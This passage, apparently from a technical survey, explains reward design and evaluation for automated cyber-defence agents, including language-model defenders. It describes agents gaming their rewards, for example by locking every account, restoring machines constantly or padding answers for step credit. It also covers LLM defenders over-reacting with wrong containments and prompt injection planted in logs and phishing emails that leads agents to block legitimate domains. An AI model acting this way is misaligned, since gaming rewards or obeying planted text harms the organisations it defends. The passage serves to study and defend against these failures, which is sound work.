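CAGE 4 accounts for disruption better because its reward penalises work that simulated users lose and services they can't reach. It also subtracts one point per Restore, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. Rice and colleagues found that this penalty makes up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss and 40.3 of the 50.89 points between KEEP and H-MARL, the two leading public defenders. About four fifths of the gap therefore reflects how many Restores each defender orders rather than how well it secures the network.

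### Charging more when the machine is busy

A fixed charge ignores the state of the machine. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, a NATO research group's design for military networks, include a sketch of an agent whose charge depends on load. The agent manages honeypots, which are decoy servers, and its reward is

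$$R = a\,\frac{\text{attacks on honeypots}}{\text{attacks on real servers}} + b\,\frac{\text{resources freed or used}}{\text{resources free now}} + c\,\frac{\text{justified calls for help}}{\text{false calls for help}}$$

The second term is negative when an action uses resources. On the payroll server, a memory capture that needs 10% of capacity incurs a penalty of 0.125*b* when 80% is free, and 0.8*b* during the monthly payroll run, when only 12.5% is free. An agent with this reward would learn to postpone heavy analysis until the server is quiet, unless the evidence of an intrusion is strong.

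An intruder could exploit this rule. Malware that encrypts files or mines cryptocurrency keeps the processor busy, which raises the penalty for every response just when the company needs one. Capping the load penalty would limit this effect.

Each of the other two terms is undefined when its denominator is zero, which would be common on a quiet day, though adding 1 to the denominator would fix this. The first term also rewards the agent for attracting more attacks to its honeypots, even if that protects nothing. Kott and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and did not train an agent with it.

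### The price of a missed intruder

The weights matter because together they determine how sure the agent has to be before it acts. Suppose isolating a workstation costs 5 points, and leaving a compromised one connected costs *L*. If the probability of compromise is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Isolating is therefore better when

$$pL > 5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{5}{L}$$

In the earlier alert example, 1% of workstations were compromised, and the probability rose to 10.8% after one alert and 59.3% after two. Applying the rule to 1,000 such workstations gives very different policies for different values of *L*:

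| Cost of a miss (*L*) | Threshold | What the agent does | Share of isolated hosts that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | Waits for two alerts | 41% |
| 100 | 5% | Acts on one alert | 89% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | Isolates hosts that raised no alert | 99% |

With *L* = 100, the detector fires in the first minute on six of the ten compromised workstations and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. The agent isolates all of them. This follows correctly from the reward, though it looks like a malfunction, because the isolations incur a penalty of about 280 points and avoid a loss of 600.

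With *L* = 2,000, even a workstation that has just had a quiet minute has a 0.42% chance of being compromised, which is above the threshold. The agent therefore takes all 1,000 workstations offline, losing 5,000 points to avoid an expected loss of 20,000. The fault is in the weighted sum itself, which treats 1,000 isolations as 1,000 separate inconveniences, although a company with no working computers has stopped operating. A penalty that rises steeply with the number of machines offline would represent this better.

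Most managers would struggle to put a number on *L*, but they can say how many clean workstations they would isolate to catch one intruder. At the threshold, that number is *L*/5 − 1. Accepting three false isolations per intruder therefore implies *L* = 20, and accepting 19 implies *L* = 100. Few managers would accept 399, which implies *L* = 2,000.

This one-step calculation is a simplification because it leaves out what the agent could learn by waiting. With *L* = 100, isolating on the first alert loses about 678 points in total, counting the four compromised workstations that raised no alert. Waiting one more minute and isolating only the workstations with two alerts loses about 670, if the intruders do no extra damage in the meantime. Acting at once is better if the delay adds more than about two points of damage for each compromised workstation isolated late. Sequential methods, such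 as the threshold policies from optimal stopping, account for this trade-off automatically.

The figures for two alerts also assume independent false alarms.

### Reward hacking

Training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the designer never intended. Suppose the payroll company wants to stop intruders who log in with stolen passwords. Its environment subtracts 1 for each step in which an intruder is logged in, and 0.5 for each account the defender locks. A careful policy might take 30 steps to find the stolen account and then lock it, for a total of −30.5. Locking all 40 employee accounts in the first step scores higher, at −20.

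The agent therefore learns to lock every account, which keeps the intruder out and earns a high training reward but leaves users unable to work. This is reward hacking, which Hicks and colleagues describe as maximising reward without producing a valid defensive policy.

The reward is wrong because it penalises locking an account regardless of how long the account stays locked. With a penalty of 0.1 per step for each locked-out employee, the mass lockout scores −420 over a 100-step episode. The careful policy, which locks out one employee for 70 steps, scores −37.5.

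Reward totals can't reveal the problem, because the hack raises them. Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the target. The separate measures of success in the problem statement guard against this, and Hicks and colleagues also recommend checking which actions the agent uses and where. In the example, the number of successful employee logins would fall to zero while the reward rose, and nearly all the agent's actions would be of one type.

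Published rewards contain similar loopholes. Yawning Titan is an abstract network simulator developed with support from the UK's defence laboratory. Bates and colleagues summarise its default reward as giving +0.5 for doing nothing and no penalty for compromised machines until they exceed 30% of the network. On a 50-machine network, an agent could collect the bonus while an intruder held 15 machines. Other terms in the full reward might discourage this, but these two work directly against the purpose of the environment.

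Iannucci and Abdelwahed ran into a milder case. In their model, closing a network connection carries a small penalty and has a 10% chance of ending an attack, so their planner could choose it tens of times in a row. With equal weights, ten attempts carry a total penalty of about 0.68 and succeed once on average, while a backup followed by a software update carries a penalty of 0.80. Repetition is the better choice in the model because every attempt has a fresh 10% chance of working, but a real intruder who reconnects once will probably reconnect every time.

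They fixed this by making the penalty grow exponentially with each use. However, a penalty that depends on past actions breaks the Markov property unless the state includes how many times the agent has used the action. Correcting the probability of success would address the cause directly.

### Shaping rewards without changing the goal

Designers add extra reward terms partly to speed up learning. If the only reward comes at the end of a long episode, an untrained agent gets little guidance about which of its hundred actions helped. Adding intermediate rewards, known as reward shaping, can create new ways to exploit the reward. For example, a bonus of +1 for each machine the defender cleans encourages it to let the intruder back in so that it can clean the machine again.

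Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number for how good it is. When the network moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let Φ be minus the number of compromised machines, with γ = 0.99. Cleaning the only compromised machine earns a reward of 0.99 × 0 − (−1) = +1. If no machine is compromised, losing one gives a reward of 0.99 × (−1) − 0 = −0.99. If the defender lets the intruder in and cleans the machine in the next step, the +1 is discounted to 0.99, so the cycle earns zero in total. With the simple bonus, each cycle would have earned a positive reward.

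The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Adding the discounted extra rewards over *T* steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The first doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so if the designer sets the final potential to zero, shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Shaping still helps the agent by giving it a signal at the step where something changed.

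The final potential is easy to overlook in episodes of fixed length. If the designer leaves it in place and the episode lasts 100 steps, the agent loses an extra 3.7 points for ten machines still compromised at the end. The agent then has a reason to clean up for the final step, but a network that keeps running has no final step.

Citing a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, Bates and colleagues note that reward shaping may bias the policy if it isn't potential-based. They consider it an open question whether a suitable potential exists when the defender sees only part of the network. The shaping terms cancel even if the agent can't see Φ, so a simulator could calculate Φ from the hidden state. But the agent would receive rewards for changes it couldn't observe, which could make learning noisier.

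### Setting a limit on downtime

A company may find it easier to state a limit than a price. "The server may be down for at most 12 minutes a week" is a normal business requirement, whereas "a minute of downtime is worth 0.4 compromised workstations" is not. Constrained reinforcement learning uses the limit directly. It looks for the policy π with the highest security reward *J_R* among those whose expected disruption *J_C* stays within a budget *B*:

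$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le B$$

The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable price for disruption:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - B\bigr)$$

Training alternates between two updates. The policy improves against the security reward minus λ times the disruption, and then the algorithm adjusts the price:

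$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - B)\bigr)$$

The step size η controls how quickly the penalty for each Restore changes. With η = 0.01 and a budget of 50 Restores per episode, a policy that uses 60 raises the penalty by 0.1, and one that uses 40 lowers it by 0.1, though never below zero. The designer chooses the budget, and training adjusts the penalty to keep the agent within it.

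In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) applied this to CAGE 4 with three budgets per episode: 50 Restores, 10 responses without visible evidence of an attack, and 20 firewall changes. Every method without constraints exceeded the Restore budget in every episode, using 311 to 430 Restores on average. A Restore occupies an agent for five steps, so the five agents can complete at most 500 in an episode. Unless the count includes orders that the simulator discarded, these policies spent most of the episode reinstalling machines.

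Silva then compared two versions of the same graph-based defender, each trained three times and tested for 200 episodes per run. The constraint cut the average number of Restores from 355.4 to 15.5 and the share of episodes over budget from 100% to 0.3%. An agent that never restored anything would also meet the budget, so containment has to be measured too. Silva accepts an episode only if the defender contains the intrusion and stays within all three budgets.

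A more elaborate version of the defender, which also estimated its worst outcomes and the attacker's state, averaged 48.2 Restores, within the budget of 50, but 13.8% of its episodes exceeded the budget. The Lagrange multiplier controls only the average, so a company that needs the limit to hold in every episode also has to block actions once the budget runs out. Silva's simpler constrained defender includes such a fallback.

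An intruder who knows about the limit on blocking could trigger enough alerts to use up the budget, then start the real attack. Keeping part of the budget for the most important machines would make this harder.

A budget also changes when the agent should act. Suppose the company with 1,000 workstations allows only ten isolations. Isolating ten workstations after one alert each would catch 1.1 intruders on average. Waiting a minute and isolating the six or so with two alerts would catch 3.6 and leave about four isolations unused.

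### Sparse and dense rewards compared

Weighted sums such as the CAGE rewards are dense, meaning they score almost every step. A sparse reward scores only a few outcomes, so the designer has fewer values to get wrong, but the agent gets less guidance. Bates and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of dense and sparse rewards in cyber defence, first in Yawning Titan and then in MiniCAGE.

The Yawning Titan experiments use networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 machines connected in a line. The attacker enters at one end and spreads from machine to machine. It attacks in 90% of steps, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy.

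They trained 25 agents for every combination of reward, network size and turn order, and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The results below are for agents trained with PPO. They measured the average number of compromised machines directly from the simulator, so that agents trained with different rewards could be compared.

| Reward | What the agent receives at each step | Compromised machines, all sizes | On 50 machines |
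|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 6.58 |
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 9.75 |
| Complex dense | −1 per compromised machine, −0.5 per restore, −0.25 per decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | 6.21 | 16.06 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 17.78 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 26.76 |

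The two rewards for a clean network clearly did best, and their advantage was largest in absolute terms on the big networks. On networks of two machines, all five rewards gave averages between 0.60 and 1.19. The same two rewards also did best on average when Bates and colleagues trained agents with a second algorithm, DQN.

The paper's breakdown by network size gives the complex dense reward an average of 8.73 compromised machines on a network of five, which is impossible. The reported overall average of 6.21 fits a value of about 1.65 there, whereas 8.73 would raise the overall average to 7.63, so the error doesn't affect the ranking.

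The penalty for total loss did worst because it is almost never applied. On a 50-machine network, even a weak defender stops the attacker from taking the last machine, so the agent receives zero whether it loses one machine or 49. When the attacker moved first, these agents had a perfect average training reward of 0.0 with 9.3 machines compromised. Bates and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent stops learning from a penalty for a rare disaster once it is good enough to avoid the disaster.

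They also tested, with ten machines, whether the reward had to be positive. An agent that received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise did almost as well as one that received +1 for a clean network and 0 otherwise. Giving +1 for every clean machine did no better than the usual dense penalties. The advantage therefore came from scoring only whether the whole network was clean.

A sparse reward still has to be one the defender can earn often enough. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that the dense reward worked better on networks of ten or more machines when the attacker moved last and the defender had no decoys. On 50 machines, agents trained with the dense reward averaged 8.30 compromised machines, compared with 12.68 for those trained with the sparse positive reward. In that setting, the network is clean at the end of a step only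 if the attacker is idle, which it is 10% of the time, so even a perfect defender rarely earns the sparse positive reward.

The Yawning Titan score also doesn't measure disruption. When the attacker moved first, the agents with the two best rewards restored a machine in all 100 steps of the episode. The complex dense reward, which penalises restores, reduced this only to 81 steps. Constant restoring is optimal in a simulator where an attack arrives almost every step and a restore takes no time, but on the payroll company's network it would mean reinstalling workstations all day.

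### The mixed result in MiniCAGE

MiniCAGE is a better test of the trade-off because its machines differ in importance. Bates and colleagues compared four rewards in MiniCAGE against the B-line attacker. The complex dense reward was the CAGE 2 default. The sparse positive reward was +1 whenever no machine was compromised beyond the attacker's foothold in the user subnet, and the sparse negative reward was −1 whenever the attacker disrupted the operational server. In the table, the risk bound is the average score in the worst 5% of cases, and lower is better in every column except the last.

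| Reward | Compromised machines | Risk bound | Disruptions of the operational server per episode | Escalations to full control on servers per episode | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 1.64 | 66 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 6.66 | 75 |
| Default CAGE 2 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 29.92 | 86 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 13.80 | 29 |

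On average, the sparse positive agent did slightly better than the default (1.29 against 1.41), though the confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51). It was much better at keeping the attacker away from the servers. About 92% of the escalations it allowed were on user workstations, where they do the least harm.

It also used fewer Restores than the default agent, although only the default reward penalizes them. It used 63 of its 66 on workstations, while the default agent used 57 of its 86 on enterprise hosts. This bias toward enterprise hosts would follow from the default penalties, because the per-step penalty for a compromised workstation is too small to justify a one-point Restore.

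But the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often when facing the sparse agent, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03 for the default agent. The sparse agent's worst cases were also worse, with a risk bound of 3.11 compared with 2.02. For a factory that depends on that server, the default reward trained the better defender. The sparse agent allowed about 28 fewer server escalations per episode but 0.25 more disruptions, so it is preferable only if one disruption is less harmful than about 113 escalations.

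Even that comparison overstates how well the sparse agent does, because it counts escalations and not how long the attacker keeps control. A server the attacker holds for the whole episode counts as one escalation, while a server the defender restores and the attacker retakes ten times counts as ten.

When Bates and colleagues scored every agent with the original CAGE 2 reward, the sparse positive agents had a worse mean than the default agents (−1.37 per step against −0.99) but a better median (−0.97 against −1.09). Most of them did well, but a few did very badly. Bates and colleagues attribute the bad results to disruptions of the operational server, each of which carries a 10-point penalty. The sparse positive agents had 0.25 more disruptions per episode, which would account for only about 2.5 of the 38 points per episode between the two means, so there must be another cause.

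They suggest that more tuning might help the sparse-reward agents explore. Another possibility is that the best way to protect the operational server is to let the attacker keep retaking the enterprise hosts, because this keeps the attacker in one place. They consider this unacceptable on a real network, where those hosts matter too.

Agents trained with the sparse negative reward allowed the most disruptions to the operational server, 4.93 per episode, even though the reward's only term was a penalty for such disruptions. This happened because the penalty, though aimed at the right goal, gave the agents no feedback on their progress before the damage occurred.

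Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default but don't claim that they are always better. They say these rewards work here partly because every episode starts with the network clean or nearly so, which means the agent collects its reward from the first steps and only has to learn to keep it. If a company switched on the agent after an intruder had taken ten machines, the agent would get no reward until it had cleaned all ten, and an untrained agent might never manage that.

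To train for that situation, the engineer could start with episodes in which the intruder holds one machine, then increase the number of compromised machines as the agent improves. Hicks and colleagues suggest a similar progression from small networks to large ones. The reward for a clean network also requires knowing for certain that no machine is compromised, which is possible only in the simulator, so an agent that kept learning on the live network would need a different reward signal.

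## Environments for language-model agents that read raw logs

A language model can read log lines directly, whereas the defenders described so far read a short list of numbers and pick an action from a fixed menu. Its environment is usually a log database and a set of tools, which are programs the model runs by writing a request in a set format. Each action is a tool call, and each observation is the text the tool returns. At the end of the episode, a program typically computes the reward by comparing the final state of the network, or the agent's answer, with a record of what the intruder did.

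For the payroll company, an episode might start with the alert on the workstation. The model queries the logs for every process that started there in the past hour and gets twelve lines, one of which shows Word starting PowerShell. It then searches for logins from that workstation, finds one to the payroll server under an administrator's name, and isolates the workstation. The program compares the list of isolated machines with the attack script's log and counts one correct isolation and no wrong ones.

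### What text gains and what it costs

When the agent reads logs as text, the designer doesn't have to turn their details into numbers, and a new workstation appears as another name in the logs. The model's pretraining also covers roughly what PowerShell is, so engineers can test a ready-made model on the first day, before any training in the environment.

However, each step costs far more when the agent is a language model. In *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), language models used Splunk, a log search product, to answer questions about two recorded intrusions. Running Claude Opus 4.8 cost $28.80 for 603 tool calls, or about five cents per call. At that price, a training run of 2.5 million steps, the length that Bates and colleagues used for their small defenders, would cost about $120,000. Training a language model therefore has to use far fewer steps.

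The model can also read only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) at once, called its context window. The environment in *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) holds 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records per episode. At 50 tokens per record, 100,000 records would take five million tokens, several times the window of most models, so the agent sees only what its queries return. When the window was 90% full, Kassianik and colleagues' software compacted the conversation, in some cases by replacing it with a summary. The agent loses any login the summary leaves out unless it searches for it again, so reading logs as text doesn't remove partial observability.

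Another difficulty is that hosted models can change their behaviour between runs. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol before and after OpenAI verified their account. Its score on the log questions fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. Its score on hacking exercises, which it had mostly refused to attempt before, rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. They don't attribute these changes to the verification alone, since the date and OpenAI's systems may also have differed.

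### How OpenSec scores containment

OpenSec, which Barnes released in early 2026, lets the agent act while an attack is in progress. The agent can query logs in a small SQL database and open emails or alerts. It can also isolate a host, block a domain or reset a user's account. It has 15 steps and ends the episode by submitting a report.

The attacker is also a language model, but it must follow a fixed sequence of steps: send a phishing email, use the stolen password, move to another machine, reach the data, and try to send it out. The environment can store and replay the attacker's choices, so two defenders that take the same actions face the same attack.

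A program calculates the reward from four parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Report | +1 for each correct field, −0.5 for each field left unknown |
| Containment | +1 for each correct action, −0.5 for each wrong one, up to a cap |
| Planted instructions | −2 each time the agent acts on planted text |
| Time | −0.1 per step |

Only executed actions earn containment credit. A report that recommends isolating a host earns none.

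Barnes tested eight ready-made models on 40 episodes each, without training any of them in the environment. These are the results as of 19 February 2026:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Wrong actions per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 7.8 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 9.8 | 0.39 |
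| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 9.0 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 4.3 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 10.6 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 10.6 | 0.69 |

The third column, which Barnes calls the false-positive rate, is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment, not the share of containment actions that were wrong, which is much lower. GPT-5.2 took 0.45 wrong containment actions for each correct one, so about 31% were wrong.

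Models can also get a better false-positive rate by doing little. Sonnet 4.5 seems the most careful, along with Kimi K2.5, but mostly because it acted less often. There is little sign that it was better at telling compromised machines from healthy ones. It took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the last stage in all 15. It took a wrong action in 18 of the other 25, and its ratio of wrong to correct actions was almost the same as GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 Codex had the lowest ratio despite acting early.

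Some of the errors are debatable. GPT-5.2 regularly isolated the machine that the attacker moves to during the intrusion, which an analyst might consider a reasonable precaution. But it also blocked harmless domains with names like "billing", which would be a serious mistake for the payroll company.

The figures are also imprecise. With 40 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's 82.5% is about 68% to 91%. A draft of the paper dated 3 February gave 97% for GPT-5.2 and 72% for Sonnet 4.5, so the results vary between versions of the test. The newest models in the table date from February 2026.

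Too large a penalty for missed attacks can make a trained agent over-react, as in the threshold calculation for isolating workstations, but these models had never trained on OpenSec's reward. Barnes suspects that they over-react because of habits from their original training. All eight opened with nearly the same sequence of queries whatever the scenario, and they took many of their containment actions before looking up any trusted evidence about the target. Checking first doesn't seem to be enough, since Sonnet 4.6 did so most often, before 72% of its actions, and still made a wrong containment in 92.5% of episodes.

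### Instructions planted in the logs

Intruders write some of the text that a defender reads. A failed login records whatever name the intruder typed, a web server logs text that the visitor's browser sent, and the intruder writes all of a phishing email. A numeric policy might count these records, but a language model reads the text and may follow instructions in it, which is called prompt injection. For example, an email to a payroll employee could include a fake security notice saying that the bank's domain has been hacked and the defender must block it. If the agent obeys, the company can't pay its staff, even though the intruder never attacked the bank.

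Every OpenSec scenario contains planted text. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions worked in at most 7.5% of episodes for any model. Text disguised as ordinary security material, such as a fake advisory or a forged log entry, influenced Opus 4.6 in 45% of episodes, Sonnet 4.6 in 42.5%, and the other six models in 15% to 25%.

The program checks whether the agent obeyed the planted text by looking for names that appear only there. It counts a violation if the agent has read the text and later uses such a name in a tool call. Searching the logs for a suspicious domain therefore counts the same as blocking it, although a careful analyst might run that same search. Counting only containment actions would distinguish searching from blocking.

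Limits outside the model protect more dependably than training alone. The payroll company's rule that only a person can approve isolating the server belongs in the program that runs the tool, where nothing written in a log can change it. The same program could refuse to block a domain unless the evidence comes from a source the intruder can't write to, such as the network sensor's connection counts. OpenSec labels its records as untrusted, corroborated or verified, so an engineer could use it to train and test such a rule.

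### Training a model in OpenSec

In a preliminary experiment, Barnes also trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, in OpenSec by reinforcement learning. The method, GDPO, normalises each part of the reward separately before combining them, so that parts with large values don't outweigh the others.

The trained model contained something in 75% of episodes and made a wrong containment in 70%. It contained 47.5% of the correct targets and submitted a report in 25% of episodes. Barnes compared it with Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model. That comparison shows that the result was poor, but measuring the effect of training would require a comparison with the same small model before training.

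The reward explains why training might encourage indiscriminate action. If a host has probability *p* of being a correct target, isolating it is worthwhile when

$$p - 0.5\,(1-p) - 0.1 > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.4$$

Once the agent reaches the cap on wrong actions, further mistakes add no penalty and the threshold falls to 0.1. In the earlier alert example, a single alert (10.8%) would then justify isolation. Barnes deliberately set no penalty for missing a target, to make over-reaction easy to see. He suggests adding one later in training, once the model picks its targets well, and rewarding the agent for finding evidence before it acts. An agent could exploit the second change by querying every host once and then isolating them all. Removing the cap would be a more direct fix.

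### Questions about an intrusion

*ExCyTIn-Bench* tests an agent's ability to investigate attacks but not to contain them. It uses eight multi-stage attacks staged on a fictional company's cloud systems, and links each alert to the accounts, files and addresses it mentions. A language model wrote 7,542 questions, 589 of which form the test set. Each question starts from one alert and asks for something connected to another, so the agent must follow a chain of evidence to answer it.

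A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer earns partial credit for any findings it contains from the chain of steps leading to the answer. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and each earlier step 0.4 times the next. For example, if the question is where the payroll database went, an agent that names the stolen account but not the destination scores 0.4, and one that also names the first compromised workstation scores 0.56. Partial credit always totals less than 0.67, so a correct answer always scores highest.

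Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average reward, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. These averages include partial credit, so the share of questions answered correctly is lower. Reward rose with more queries at first, but levelled off between 15 and 25 turns.

GPT-4o scored 0.459 with alerts alone, 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with raw logs alone. The questions came from the alert tables, so the raw logs were mostly a distraction. An environment that supplies alerts partly measures how well the agent reads the output of other detectors, a skill that won't help against an intrusion those detectors miss.

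Newer models do much better on guided questions of this kind. In the Splunk test by Kassianik and colleagues, from July 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% of the points and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.4%. But the data set has been public since 2017, so models may have learned some of the answers in training. Opus 4.8 still scored 74.8% when given the questions and some earlier answers but no access to the logs, whereas Fable 5 scored 19.9%, so Fable 5's result is better evidence of skill at reading logs. Choosing the right queries helped more than making many of them. Fable 5 made about three tool calls per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 48 and scored only 73.0%.

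Finding an intrusion without a question to start from is much harder. Chona and colleagues asked models to find the exact times of malicious events and used a program to check the answers against detection rules. The best of five models, Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the events. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that in a later, larger run with a limit of 50 queries, Opus 4.6 averaged 46% success and cost 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. The 3.8% and 46% figures probably measure different things. To pass either run, a model had to find at least about half the events for every type of attacker tactic, and none did.

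### A planner built on a small model

A language model can also plan a response without reinforcement learning. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2026), presented at the NDSS security conference, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu used supervised learning to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on 68,000 incidents paired with correct responses. Only 500 of these examples came from attacks in their own test network. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, generated the rest.

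The planner reads the logs, looks up current information on any vulnerabilities they mention, and proposes three actions. For each action, it uses the same model to simulate three ways the recovery might continue, then picks the action with the shortest average predicted recovery. Recovery is complete when the model predicts that six stages are finished, including containing the attack, preserving the evidence and restoring services.

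The planner's average recovery time was 13.46 on logs from 25 incidents and five false alarms, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17.09 for DeepSeek-R1 and 17.28 for o3. The often-quoted 22% improvement is relative to o3, and the improvement over Gemini, the best of the three, is 17%. The planner and o3 had nearly the same average recovery time on CICIDS2017, one of the four data sets.

These times count each action as one unit, or two if it includes unnecessary steps, so they reflect the length of the plan more than the minutes it takes. The researchers' example plan has four actions, which take 1, 120, 25 and 5 minutes. It would score 4 here, and cutting the two-hour copying of evidence would improve the score no more than cutting the one-minute step.

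Fine-tuning contributed most. Removing it raised the average from 13.46 to 25.68, while removing the lookahead raised the average to 20.87. Some of the benefit may be stylistic, since the model could already name the right type of action before fine-tuning and mainly learned to phrase actions like those in the training data.

The planner also matched policies trained with PPO on two simulated incidents, CAGE 2 without decoys and an intrusion-response simulation. PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident, while the planner needed none but took longer to make each decision.

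The lookahead is only as good as the model's predictions. Hammar and colleagues prove that the planner avoids useless actions, provided at least one of its candidates is useful, when

$$\delta > 2\eta\, J\,(\tilde{J} + 1)$$

δ is the least recovery time that a useful action saves, η is the total error in the model's predictions of what happens next (at most 2), and *J* and *J̃* are the longest actual and predicted recovery times. With δ = 1 and recovery times of 13, the guarantee holds only if η is below 0.003. No model is likely to predict an intruder that accurately, so the measured results support the method better than the guarantee does.

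### Credit for steps and credit for outcomes

The simplest way to train an agent is to reward only the outcome, which a program can often check. *Minerva* (2026) trained models on threat intelligence, where many answers are standard identifiers that a program can compare exactly. Its training method improved the average score across 12 benchmarks, most clearly on structured answers. But outcome rewards are sparse. If success takes six good queries in a row and an untrained model gets each right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 64 attempts, and the other 63 all get the same reward no matter how many of their queries were good.

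Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), in *I2C-GRPO*, tried the opposite. They trained Qwen3-4B to investigate network alerts, rewarding it for the questions it asked and ignoring whether its final verdict was right. They took 1,536 points from recorded investigations and had three large models propose what to ask next at each one. Other models then ranked the findings those questions aimed at. In training, the small model writes eight possible next steps, a judge model matches each to the ranked findings, and the training favours those that score above the group's average. With *K* findings on the list, the reward is

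$$r = \frac{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{matched}} (K + 1 - k)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (K + 1 - k)^2}$$

For a list of three findings, the weights are 9, 4 and 1. A question about the top finding, such as whether the payroll login came from the workstation, scores 9/14, or 0.64, while a question about the other two scores 0.36. With equal weights, the second question would have scored higher.

The method never runs the questions during training, so training takes little compute and each decision becomes a contextual bandit problem. In full investigations of denial-of-service alerts, the trained model had an F1 score of 0.869 and raised false alarms on 3.15% of benign alerts, compared with 0.701 and 10.27% for GPT-5-mini. A fifth of the test alerts were malicious. If only 1% were, about one in five of the trained model's "malicious" verdicts would be correct at the same error rates.

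Agents can also exploit step credit. The judge rewards a finding even if the model merely asserts it, and asking any question earns a bonus of 0.2. When Zloof and colleagues removed the reward for findings but kept the question bonus and a small format bonus, investigations became longer and the F1 score fell to 0.308. ExCyTIn-Bench's partial credit would have a similar weakness in training, because an agent could list in its answer every account and address it came across.

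The result also does not show that step credit works better than outcome credit, because every trained alternative that Zloof and colleagues compared learned from individual steps and none learned from whether the verdict was correct.

A combined reward seems sensible for the payroll company. The environment could give the largest reward for correct containment, subtract for every wrong isolation with no cap on the total, and add a small reward the first time a query returns a record that proves part of the attack. A program can check which records qualify without a judge, because the attack script logged its own actions. Rewarding each record only once removes the incentive to repeat a query. The agent might still learn to request as many records as possible, so the environment should also limit how many lines each query returns.

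## Testing the trained agent and its environment

A high training reward can mean that the agent has learned to contain intruders, but it can also mean that the environment is too easy, that the agent has found a bug in the simulator, or that one training run was lucky. The tests in this section help to distinguish between these explanations, and most need only the simulator.

### Three agents that learn nothing

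Before training, the engineer should run three simple defenders with the same observations and available actions as the learning agent. One picks actions at random, one does nothing, and one follows a fixed rule, such as isolating a host after two alerts in a row.

The do-nothing agent's score is the baseline for judging every other score. In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues found that doing nothing loses 6,593 points per episode, while KEEP loses 187 and H-MARL loses 136. Both defenders avoid at least 97% of the loss, so beating the do-nothing agent does little to show which defender is better.

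Passive agents can also expose bugs in the simulator. Rice and colleagues ran two more passive agents, one that always monitors and one that alternates between sleeping and analysing hosts. Both got exactly the same score as the do-nothing agent, as they should have, because none of these actions changes the network and all three runs used the same random numbers.

The random agent shows how much of the performance comes from the available actions. McFadden and colleagues tested this in an environment where the agent edits a record of a malicious program's behaviour until a detector classifies it as harmless. Random edits were already effective. Trained agents could do better, but much of their success came from the list of available edits. Likewise, if restores are instant and carry no penalty, a defender that restores random hosts may keep a small network fairly clean.

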